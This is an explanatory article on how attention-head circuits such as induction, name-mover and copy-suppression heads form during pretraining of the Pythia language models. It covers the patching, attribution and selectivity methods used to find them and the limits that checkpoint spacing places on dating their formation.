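# How circuits form during the pretraining of the Pythia language models

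## Circuits, checkpoints and the Pythia models

A circuit is a small group of components inside a neural network that together carry out one task. Circuit formation is the process by which the network acquires these groups during training. The tasks studied in language models are simple, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in a text or working out which of two people received a drink. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have mostly looked for circuits in finished models. To find out when a circuit formed, they need copies of the same model saved at many points during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Each of the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, comes with 154 such copies.

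### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in a series of steps. Each step compares the model's predictions with real text and changes the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

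Pythia models are transformers, which researchers usually analyze using the approach in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the smallest Pythia model, 5,120 in the largest). That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. The stream does no processing itself. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless another component cancels it. A component "reads from" the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes to" it when it adds its result.

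Attention heads, several to a layer, move information between token positions. For each position $i$ a head computes a set of attention weights $a_{ij}$, one for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and these add up to one. When $a_{ij}$ is large, the head "attends" from $i$ to $j$. What the head then adds to the stream at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of learned weights. A different learned matrix, $W_{QK}$, sets the attention weights by comparing the vector at $i$ with the vector at each $j$. So the place a head attends to and the content it carries away from there depend on separate weights.

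The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. An MLP multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) picture each unit of the MLP as a pattern detector, paired with a vector that is added to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. In many transformers, the MLP's input includes the output of the attention heads in its own layer. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so a head can influence only the MLPs of later layers.

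After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum (apart from a rescaling step), with one term for every head and every MLP, so a researcher can calculate how much a single head added to the logit of "Mary". If one token's logit is $d$ higher than another's, that token is $e^d$ times as probable.

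### What a circuit is

A model can be represented as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit is a small subgraph of attention heads, MLPs and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, add that it should be the smallest subgraph that still produces the behaviour when researchers corrupt everything outside it. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections.

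A circuit is always defined relative to a particular task. The same attention head can serve in several circuits, and a subgraph that explains one kind of sentence may be useless for another. The boundary of a circuit is not sharp either. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 heads. They reported that it failed their most demanding tests, which check, among other things, whether the circuit leaves anything out.

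### The induction head, step by step

The best-known circuit, the induction circuit, needs only two attention heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A model with a working induction circuit raises the probability that "sat" comes next. In the general pattern A B ... A, "cat" is A and "sat" is B.

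In the first step, a previous-token head in an early layer, which attends to the token just before the current one, attends from "sat" to "cat". It writes information about "cat" into the residual stream at "sat", marking it as the previous token. It does the same at every other position in the text.

The second step happens at the second "cat", in a later layer. The induction head compares the current token with the labels that the first head left along the text. The label at "sat" matches, so the induction head attends to "sat" rather than to the earlier "cat". It then increases the logit of "sat", which makes "sat" a more likely continuation. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls these two operations prefix matching and copying.

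A model with a single layer has no induction heads because the second head needs the output of the first, which it can get only from a layer below. Since the rule holds whatever A and B are, Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads by feeding a model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Knowing which words tend to follow which doesn't help predict random tokens, so a head that makes the right token more likely on the second pass must be using the repetition.

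### Four tasks and the heads behind them

Much of the work on Pythia's circuits uses four tasks that Tigges and colleagues took from earlier studies of other models. They chose these tasks partly because even small models can do them.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of continuing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A model can do this by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small for each of these steps. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to its earlier occurrence, here from the second "John" to the first, and writes a signal that the name is repeated. An S-inhibition head (S stands for the subject, John) uses that signal to steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. A name-mover head attends to a name in the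 prompt, which should now be "Mary", and copies it to the output. Previous-token heads and induction heads also belong to the circuit and provide a second way to detect that "John" has occurred before. Over many such sentences, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference (the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one) of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

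Wang and colleagues also found heads that make the correct name less likely, and speculated that these protect the model from high loss when it is overconfident. Ferrando and colleagues class them as copy-suppression heads, a type that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) identified in *Copy Suppression*. These heads lower the probability of a token that appeared earlier and that the model already predicts strongly.

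The greater-than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 make sense. Because there are 67 right answers, the score is the total probability of the endings 33 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 32, rather than a single logit difference. In GPT-2 small, attention heads pass the starting year to later MLPs, which compute which endings are valid. Tigges and colleagues count successor heads among the components that help. These heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday.

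In the gendered-pronoun task, the prompt is "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" and the model should give a higher probability to "he" than to "she". In subject-verb agreement, the prompt is "The keys on the cabinet" and the model should give a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Both tasks depend mostly on MLPs. Researchers have a much better vocabulary for attention heads than for MLPs, so how the model does these tasks is harder to describe in terms of named parts.

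Two other kinds of head are not specific to these tasks. The output of a function-vector head contains a compact representation of the task that examples in the prompt demonstrate, such as "give the opposite" after *hot, cold; big, small*. Adding this representation to the residual stream can make a model perform the task on a prompt with no examples. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that draws a large share of attention regardless of the text's content, and an attention-sink head puts most of its attention there. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it cannot attend to nothing, and attending to the first token is the nearest substitute.

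### The Pythia suite

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built the models described in *Pythia* (2023) so that others could study how language models develop during training and how that development changes with size. They found no existing public model family that combined public training data, a known and constant data order, and enough checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. GPT-Neo had the most, with 30 checkpoints for some of its models. The developers state in the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the smallest model, that the suite is for research and not for deployment.

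There are eight sizes, which take their names from the total number of weights, or parameters:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

The 1B model has only a third as many heads as the 410M model, so the number of heads does not rise steadily with model size. This matters when counting heads of a given type across the suite. The parameter counts in the models' names include the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which make up a large share of the small models. Only 19 million of Pythia-70M's 70 million parameters lie outside these tables.

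All the models trained on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books and computer code. Within the suite, every size received the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes at the same step cannot come from the training data. EleutherAI also trained a second set of eight models on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That version is shorter, at about 207 billion tokens, so those models begin a second pass through it shortly before step 99,000.

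Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, at every model size. To convert a step to a token count one multiplies by that figure:

| Step | Tokens so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million |
| 256 | 0.54 billion |
| 512 | 1.07 billion |
| 1000 | 2.10 billion |
| 2000 | 4.19 billion |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion |

The 154 checkpoints are unevenly spaced. EleutherAI saved the untrained model at step 0, then saved at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on in powers of two up to 512, and then every thousand steps from 1000 to 143,000. A head that is absent at step 512 and fully formed at step 1000 could have formed at any point in the billion tokens between them, either abruptly or gradually. The later gaps are about twice as wide. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their own models at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, a range that would include only one Pythia checkpoint,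 step 2000.

The same limit applies to any measurement on the suite. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the geometry of Pythia-1.4B's internal vectors over 19 checkpoints and found an abrupt change between steps 256 and 512. Nobody can date the change more precisely from the published checkpoints because there are none between those two steps.

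An older release, Pythia v0, can cause confusion because it differs from the newer one in two ways. It lacks the checkpoints before step 1000, and its 160M, 410M and 1.4B models trained on batches of about 4 million tokens, so each of their steps covers twice as much text as a step in the newer release.

The Pythia models are old and small by 2026 standards. They were not large even at release, when the biggest Pythia model had 12 billion parameters and the biggest OPT and BLOOM models, already public, had 175 and 176 billion. The card for Pythia-70M lists scores of 25.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing yields 25%, and 0.3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The models also lack the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They are useful for studying how simple mechanisms form, but on their own they are a poor guide to how current commercial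 systems work.

### What a timeline can add

A finished model shows which parts exist and how they connect, but not which formed first. The two-step account of induction heads predicts that a previous-token head forms first, because a head that matches labels is of no use until another head writes them. If induction heads regularly passed their test well before any previous-token head had formed, the account would be wrong or incomplete for those models. A single snapshot from the end of training cannot test this prediction, because both heads are already in place. Two of the questions in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* are of the same sort: why models have more than one induction head, and how these heads depend on one another.

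Timing also helps show whether a component explains an ability. A head that forms after the model can already do a task did not cause that ability, even if the head becomes important later. When a head and an ability appear together, there is only weak evidence that the head caused the ability, because much changes at once early in training and the two may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues classify their own evidence from coinciding dates as correlational and rely on interventions for causal evidence.

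Tigges and colleagues point out that most circuit research examines a single snapshot at the end of pretraining, whereas companies often keep training the models they deploy. The circuit at step 143,000 might be the only one the model ever had for a task, or the latest of several. A head might also take on a function and later lose it, which the final weights would not show.

Because the data order is public, a researcher can change the text that follows a checkpoint and retrain from there. Biderman and colleagues did this with four model sizes, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training, and the retrained models made fewer stereotyped choices on a test that links pronouns to occupations. They also tested the models throughout training on questions about things that are common or rare in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy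 began to correlate with frequency only after step 65,000, which is 136 billion tokens and about 45% of the way into training. A researcher with only the final weights could have found this correlation but not when it appeared.

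## How a circuit is found and dated at a checkpoint

To date a circuit, researchers look for it in successive checkpoints and note the first one where it appears. Their methods come from work on fully trained models. Most of these methods change something inside the model and measure how its answer changes.

### Patching a single component

Patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail. For IOI, Tigges and colleagues pair the clean prompt about John and Mary, which ends "John gave a drink to", with a corrupted prompt that ends "Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one.

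Researchers run the model on both prompts and save the output of every attention head and MLP. They then run the clean prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the corrupted prompt and let the later layers compute from that. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls, the head carries information that the model uses to choose between the names. If the difference barely changes, either the head plays no part in the choice or other heads compensate for the change.

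The two prompts share nearly everything, including the grammar and the need for a name next. A component that handles only these shared features has about the same output on both prompts, so swapping its output has little effect. Patching therefore finds the components that respond to the difference between the prompts, and a different corrupted prompt can give a different circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally". This leaves the model about evenly split between John and Mary, whereas the corrupted prompt above reverses its preference.

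A cruder option is ablation, which sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Setting it to zero is risky because later layers may never receive such an input in normal use, so the model can break even if the component was unimportant. Hanna and colleagues consider using the average a reasonable alternative to patching.

### Path patching

Patching a head can show that it matters, but not which later components use its output. Path patching, the method Wang and colleagues used to trace the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, tests one route at a time. Each route runs from a sender, the head under test, to one or more receivers, which are later components that might use the sender's output.

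1. Run the model on both prompts and save the outputs of all the heads.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender fixed at its corrupted output and every other head fixed at its clean output. Save the values that the receivers compute.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receivers, which take the values from step 2.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

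Since step 2 freezes all the other heads, the sender's change can't reach the receivers by way of another head.

Researchers start at the output and work backward. In IOI, they first find the heads that directly change the logits, which include the name-mover heads. They then treat the name-mover heads as receivers and look for the heads that influence them, which are the S-inhibition heads. From there, they find the induction and duplicate-token heads in the same way. To compare checkpoints, Tigges and colleagues also divide the effect of the heads of the expected type at each stage by the effect of all the heads that could influence the same receivers. This share would fall if heads of some unknown type took over a stage during training. If the share is stable, the model still solves the task in the same way, even if different heads now perform the same roles.

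### Scoring every connection at once

Path patching takes many runs and some human judgement, so it is slow to repeat over dozens of checkpoints. Patching every connection (edge) automatically also takes a lot of compute, because each edge needs its own forward pass (one run of the model on a batch of prompts). GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing a model of that size at 154 checkpoints would take about five million passes for a single task.

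Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects from gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss would change if some internal value changed slightly. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training performs at every step, yields the gradient for the input of every component at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

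where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt $s$, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. For IOI the loss $L$ is minus the logit difference. So the formula takes the change that corruption would make to the signal and multiplies it by how sensitive the loss is to that signal. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, however many there are.

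The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the clean and corrupted values. Where the loss is flat around the clean value, the gradient and the score are close to zero, even if the full swap would change the answer. This can happen when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token, because small changes to its input then barely change where it attends.

Hanna and colleagues address this problem with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They average the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

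$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. The model can process a vector halfway between those for "John" and "Mary", even though it corresponds to no word. With $m = 5$, the chosen value, the gradients come from blends that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. This takes about five times as much gradient computation as EAP, but the amount still doesn't grow with the number of edges.

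On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits that were at least as faithful as those from EAP, and on many tasks more faithful. Exact patching of each edge still did better in some cases. Circuits from both fast methods shared most of their components with circuits researchers had found by hand, so this overlap doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. When edges are scored separately, two heads that can do the same job may both get low scores because removing either one has little effect, and better gradients can't fix this.

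### The smallest circuit that still works

Scores rank the edges but don't say how many belong to the circuit. To settle this, researchers test candidate circuits for faithfulness. They run the clean prompt while every edge outside the candidate carries its value from the corrupted prompt, and measure how much of the model's performance survives. Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

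$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $b$ is the whole model's score on the clean prompts, $b'$ is its score on the corrupted prompts and $c$ is the score of the circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than a fully corrupted one. Percentages on this scale differ from percentages of the raw score. If the model's logit difference is 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones, a circuit with a logit difference of 1.8 has a faithfulness of 0.8 but only 60% of the raw score.

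Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance. They add edges greedily by absolute score, so the circuit can include edges that work against the right answer. They find its size by binary search between one edge and 5% of all edges, testing at each step whether a circuit of the middle size meets the 80% threshold. In a model with as many edges as GPT-2 small, this takes about 11 tests. The search relies on bigger circuits being more faithful, which is usually true but not guaranteed.

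A circuit that passes can still leave out parts the model uses. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to check for this, and that the best-known test, from Wang and colleagues, takes so much work that few people run it.

The circuit found also still depends on the corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which different corruptions of the same task led to systematically different circuits, and in which circuits from a fixed sentence template failed on paraphrases. It proposes ranking components without a corrupted prompt, by computing gradients for several paraphrases of a prompt and keeping the directions that the gradients share. This assumes that what varies between paraphrases is due to wording. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the paper reports rankings that match or beat those of the EAP family.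 The method ranks heads and MLP matrices but not the connections between them, and the paper still uses corrupted activations to judge the rankings. Using the same prompt pairs at every checkpoint makes the dates comparable with one another, though a different set of pairs might shift them all.

### Scores for single heads

Another approach scores each head in the model by how closely it resembles a known type of head. Three of these scores use a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice in a row. If the sequence is 50 tokens long, then during the second pass a duplicate-token head attends 50 places back, to the earlier copy of the current token, and an induction head attends 49 places back, to the token after that copy. A previous-token head attends one place back in both passes. Each score is the head's average attention at the relevant distance, and the induction score is also called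 the prefix-matching score.

These scores measure only where a head attends, while other tests measure what it writes. To get a copy score for name-mover heads, Tigges and colleagues take the residual stream at a name, multiply it by the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and convert the result to logits. This simulates a head that attends perfectly to the name. The score is the proportion of cases in which the name is among the top five tokens. The test for successor heads is similar. Given "Tuesday", the head should raise the logit of "Wednesday" more than that of any other item in a list of numbers, days and months, and the score is the proportion of items for which it does.

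Copy suppression is harder to measure because it depends on what the model already predicts. McDougall and colleagues remove everything a head does except copy suppression, then compare how far the model's predictions move with how far they move when all of the head's behaviour is removed. If the predictions move only a fifth as far, copy suppression explains 80% of what the head does.

### Selectivity and its threshold

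A researcher who wants a list of induction heads has to decide how high a score must be. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses selectivity, the ratio of a head's attention at the expected position to a baseline. The test material is 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with random filler, a pair A B, more filler and finally A again. At that last token, an induction head should attend to B. Xu gives the formula as

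$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions, here 256 and 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit at 50 or more, which by this formula means putting about 20% of its attention on one token out of 256. The threshold for previous-token heads is 100.

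By this formula no head could score above 255, yet Xu reports a selectivity of 98 million for one previous-token head in Pythia-1B. The calculation must therefore use a smaller baseline, presumably the head's own average attention to the other positions. In that case a score of 50 corresponds to about 16% of the head's attention, so the threshold is about as strict as under the stated formula. Very high scores, however, reflect how little attention the head gives to other positions more than how well it performs its function.

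The threshold of 50 came from Pythia-410M, where removing all 11 heads above it reduced accuracy on the test sequences from 3.7% to zero. Xu then applied it to other models and checked it by varying the cutoff. In the finished Pythia-1B model the results were:

| Selectivity of removed heads | Number of heads | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 4.05% |
| 50 or more | 3 | 0.25% |
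| 30 or more | 6 | 0.05% |
| 10 or more | 11 | 0% |

Pythia-1B's induction circuit has three, six or eleven heads depending on the cutoff, so a claim such as "the circuit has formed" also depends on the cutoff. The accuracies are also low to begin with, because the model must predict one exact token from a single earlier occurrence among random filler.

Dating a circuit also requires a threshold that means the same thing early and late in training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tests this by measuring selectivity for a randomly chosen position instead of the correct one, with 500 draws at each of five Pythia-1B checkpoints from step 1000 to step 143,000. The 99th percentile of these chance scores stays between 1.45 and 2.08, so a threshold of 50 is far above the noise at all five checkpoints and doesn't need adjusting for noise. The highest chance score ranges from 7 to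 768, because the random position is sometimes the one on which a head concentrates. A threshold based on that maximum would be useless. Xu calibrated the threshold of 50 by removing heads from finished models, so the stable percentile doesn't show that a head with a selectivity of 50 matters equally at every checkpoint.

Researchers often run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory, but this format rounds very small values to zero. Xu found that this happened to the baseline attention values in early Pythia-1B checkpoints, which left the ratio undefined. Those checkpoints need 32-bit numbers. Otherwise, a researcher who doesn't notice the error could conclude that the head is missing.

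### Testing heads by removing them

A head may attend to the right token without helping the model perform the task. For example, two heads can attend to the same name while one raises its logit and the other lowers it. Researchers therefore remove the candidate heads to test whether they are responsible for the model's performance on the task.

Xu sets the outputs of all the listed heads to zero at once, because removing them one at a time can hide their importance. In a small model that Xu trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, removing the most important of four heads reduced accuracy from 84% to 60%, but removing all four reduced it to 15%.

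Removing any group of heads may do some damage, so Xu also removes the same number of other, randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In Pythia-1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0.25% without the three induction heads and was 4.40% without three random heads. The drop therefore doesn't come from disturbing those layers in general. The comparison also partly answers the objection to zeroing heads, since the random heads are zeroed too.

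A single random control group could make the same circuit look either crucial or ordinary, depending on the draw. When Xu drew a control group to match the eleven-head version of the circuit, removing that group raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. With eight further draws, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30% and averaged 8.02%. Xu tried several explanations for the extreme result, but none held up. Xu recommends at least five draws whenever the effect of the control is large or has an unexpected sign.

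Removing heads also reveals some that a search by attention pattern misses. Removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia-1B reduces induction accuracy to zero, although none of them is among the three heads that pass the induction threshold. This fits the two-step account of induction. Xu found a less expected case in OLMoE, a model from another family. One of its heads never scores above 1 for induction and attends to earlier copies of the current token, but removing it lowers induction accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The induction threshold thus finds only heads with one attention pattern, while the mechanism can include heads with other patterns.

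### Choosing what to date

The simplest way to follow a circuit through training is to identify its heads in the final model and look up their scores at earlier checkpoints. This shows when those heads acquired their function, but it misses any head that performed that function early on and later stopped. The alternative is to screen every head at each checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, this reveals a head that is not among the final three but had an induction selectivity of 164 at step 3000, close to the strongest head's 172. Its score fell to about the threshold by the end of training.

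The two procedures can give different dates for what seems to be the same event. Pythia-1B's final induction circuit, traced backward, is complete only at 80 billion tokens, when the last of its three heads passes the threshold. But a fresh screen of the model finds at least five induction heads by about 6 billion tokens. The earlier date is the better estimate of when the model acquired induction heads, since the later one depends on which heads belong to the final circuit.

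Extracting a circuit with EAP-IG at each checkpoint is also a fresh search, but it is unreliable early in training. The method attributes the gap between the model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts to individual edges, and there is hardly any gap before the model can do the task. Suppose the logit difference is 0.02 on the clean prompts and −0.01 on the corrupted ones. A few edges that happen to raise one name's logit by a few hundredths will pass the faithfulness test, and the search may well find different edges on another batch of prompts. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from checkpoints with poor task performance are generally not meaningful.

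Extraction therefore can't establish that the parts of a circuit were ready before the ability appeared, because it isn't reliable until the model has the ability. Head scores on random tokens don't depend on whether the model can do IOI or any other task, so they can detect a previous-token head or an induction head that forms before the ability appears. They are weaker evidence of what the head contributes at that point, for the same reasons that removal tests are necessary.

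### How a gap between checkpoints moved a date

The induction circuit of Pythia-1B shows how much a date can depend on the checkpoints a researcher examines. Xu dates it to about 6 billion tokens, the first point in the main set of checkpoints where at least three heads have a selectivity of 50 or more. L4H4 (head 4 in layer 4, counting from zero), the strongest induction head in the final model, has a selectivity of 3.9 at step 512 and 171.8 at step 3000, the next checkpoint in the set.

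Token counts are safest when computed from the steps, because two labels in the paper's list of checkpoints are too low by a factor of two. The list gives 8.4 million tokens for step 8 and 67 million for step 64, but at 2,097,152 tokens per step, the correct figures are 16.8 million and 134 million. The labels for steps 512 and 3000 are correct.

The main set of checkpoints skips steps 1000 and 2000. But Xu measured the chance scores at step 1000 and also recorded the highest real induction selectivity there, at 125.

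| Step | Tokens | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 3.9 (L4H4) |
| 1000 | 2.10 billion | 125.5 (strongest head) |
| 2000 | 4.19 billion | not measured |
| 3000 | 6.29 billion | 171.8 (L4H4) |

At least one head had therefore passed the threshold by 2.10 billion tokens, a third of the published date. Since the fresh screening found no induction heads before step 3000 in the main set, the first one probably crossed the threshold between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. However, one entry in the same paper has a third of the final circuit in place at 0.5 billion tokens, which conflicts with this estimate. Any cutoff from 10 to 100 would give the same result at step 1000. The published date of 6 billion tokens comes from the gap in the set of checkpoints.

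The measurement at step 1000 gives only the highest score, not the number of heads that passed, so it can't date the three-head milestone. Three heads may have been in place by step 1000, by step 2000 or only by step 3000, which puts the milestone between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens. Screening the checkpoints at steps 1000 and 2000 would narrow that range.

The same gap affects conclusions that build on the date. Xu also tracks how varied each head's output is across the test sequences, and for L4H4 this measure rises sharply by step 256, or 0.54 billion tokens. Xu concludes that the rise comes about 12 times earlier, in tokens, than the head's induction selectivity. If L4H4 was the strong head at step 1000, the factor is at most about 4. The gap also affects comparisons with the models studied by Olsson and colleagues, who reported a range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Pythia-1B would be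 later than those models if the date is 6 billion tokens, but earlier if its first induction head formed by 2.10 billion. A formation date is therefore better stated as an interval, from the last checkpoint that failed the test to the first that passed.

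## Circuits extracted at every checkpoint for four tasks

Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits for the four tasks described earlier at every published checkpoint of six Pythia models. They concluded that models of different sizes learn a task after about the same number of tokens, and that the attention heads used for a task form at about the same time as the model becomes able to do it. They also concluded that the algorithm for a task stays the same even when different heads take over parts of it.

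If the claim about the algorithm holds, an analysis of a finished model also describes, in outline, how the model worked for most of its training. Tigges and colleagues tested the claim only on the IOI task, and only once every type of head in the circuit had formed.

### What the study measured

Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits from six models, ranging from 70M to 2.8B parameters. For Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, they measured only task performance, because extracting circuits would have taken too much compute. With four tasks and 154 checkpoints per model, they ran 3,696 extractions. Each one combined EAP-IG with the 80% faithfulness test described earlier.

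| Task | Prompts | Change in the corrupted prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 70 | The second "John" becomes "Mary" | Logit difference |
| Gendered pronoun | 70 | A man's name becomes a woman's, or the reverse | Logit difference |
| Greater-than | 200 | The last two digits of the starting year become 01 | Probability difference |
| Subject-verb agreement | 200 | The subject changes number, as from "keys" to "key" | Probability difference |

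The researchers would have preferred to use logit differences for all four tasks, but they used probabilities for greater-than and subject-verb agreement because these tasks have several right answers. Probabilities may be worse at revealing components that work against the right answer, so the circuits for these two tasks may leave out some such components.

Seventy prompts is a small set, but larger sets of IOI prompts did not give significantly better results.

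### When the models learn the tasks

On each task, all the models except Pythia-70M end training with about the same performance, which is expected because the tasks were chosen to be ones small models can do. Once a model begins to learn a task, its performance rarely falls by much. Pythia-2.8B's performance on gendered pronouns dips slightly after it learns them, and Pythia-70M gets worse at subject-verb agreement near the end of training.

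The speed of learning surprised Tigges and colleagues more. Larger models often learn faster than small ones, but on these tasks extra size stops helping beyond a fairly small model. All models above 70M learn gendered pronouns at roughly the same rate, and the same is true of greater-than for all models above 160M. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learn fastest, while the learning curves of the 6.9B and 12B models look more like Pythia-160M's. The researchers found a similar levelling-off in EleutherAI's records for four multiple-choice benchmarks on science and everyday reasoning.

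The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precise "the same time" can be. There are no checkpoints between 2.10 and 4.19 billion tokens, so a model that learns a task at 2.2 billion tokens and one that learns it at 4.1 billion would first show the ability at the same checkpoint. The data can rule out large differences in when models of different sizes learn a task, but not a twofold difference this early in training.

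Tigges and colleagues suggest that the frequency of a task in the shared training text determines when models learn it. This would explain why model size has so little effect, but not why the two largest models learn IOI more slowly than the mid-sized ones. Without circuits for those two models, it is unclear whether their name-mover heads form later or something else slows their learning.

### When the heads appear

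Tigges and colleagues tracked induction, successor, copy-suppression and name-mover heads to find out whether particular heads determine how quickly the models learn the tasks. At each checkpoint they scored every head in the extracted circuit for each type, added up the scores, and rescaled the totals across checkpoints.

In most models, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens, which broadly matches the range Olsson and colleagues reported. Greater-than ability follows immediately. Successor heads, which also help with greater-than, appear at about the same time. Name-mover heads appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1000 to 4000, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads appear in the same range, but how quickly they form and how strong they are vary more from model to model.

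Successor behaviour later declines, but performance on the greater-than task does not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may be doing the job, each with a larger effect on the logits. The summed score can't distinguish this from a real loss of importance, because it measures how well heads fit a type rather than how much they change the model's answer.

Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that these heads are responsible for the abilities, because the two emerge at matching points in training and path patching confirms that the heads matter in Pythia's circuits. The path patching supports a causal role once the circuit exists. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the totals include only heads inside the extracted circuit, and extraction is unreliable before the model can do the task. Counting this way makes heads and abilities more likely to appear at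 the same time.

The researchers also propose that the speed at which the heads form limits how fast large models can learn. That would explain why performance levels off, but it leaves open why the heads don't form sooner in a larger model.

### How Pythia-160M finds the right name

Tigges and colleagues analyzed the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M most closely. They traced the circuit in the finished model with path patching. In the order in which the model computes them, the steps are:

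1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. In larger Pythia models, duplicate-token heads also contribute to this step, but in Pythia-160M they do not.
2. S-inhibition heads use that signal to tell the name-mover heads which name is repeated and where it stands in the prompt.
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads attend to names that appeared earlier and lower their logits.

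Copy suppression makes the right answer more likely in Pythia, but less likely in GPT-2 small. Pythia already gives both names a high probability before the signal reaches these heads. The heads then lower the probability of "John", the name that has appeared most often, which makes the model more likely to choose "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads influence the name-mover heads but not the copy-suppression heads. Pythia-160M can therefore predict "Mary" over the other name in two partly separate ways, by promoting the right name or by demoting the wrong one.

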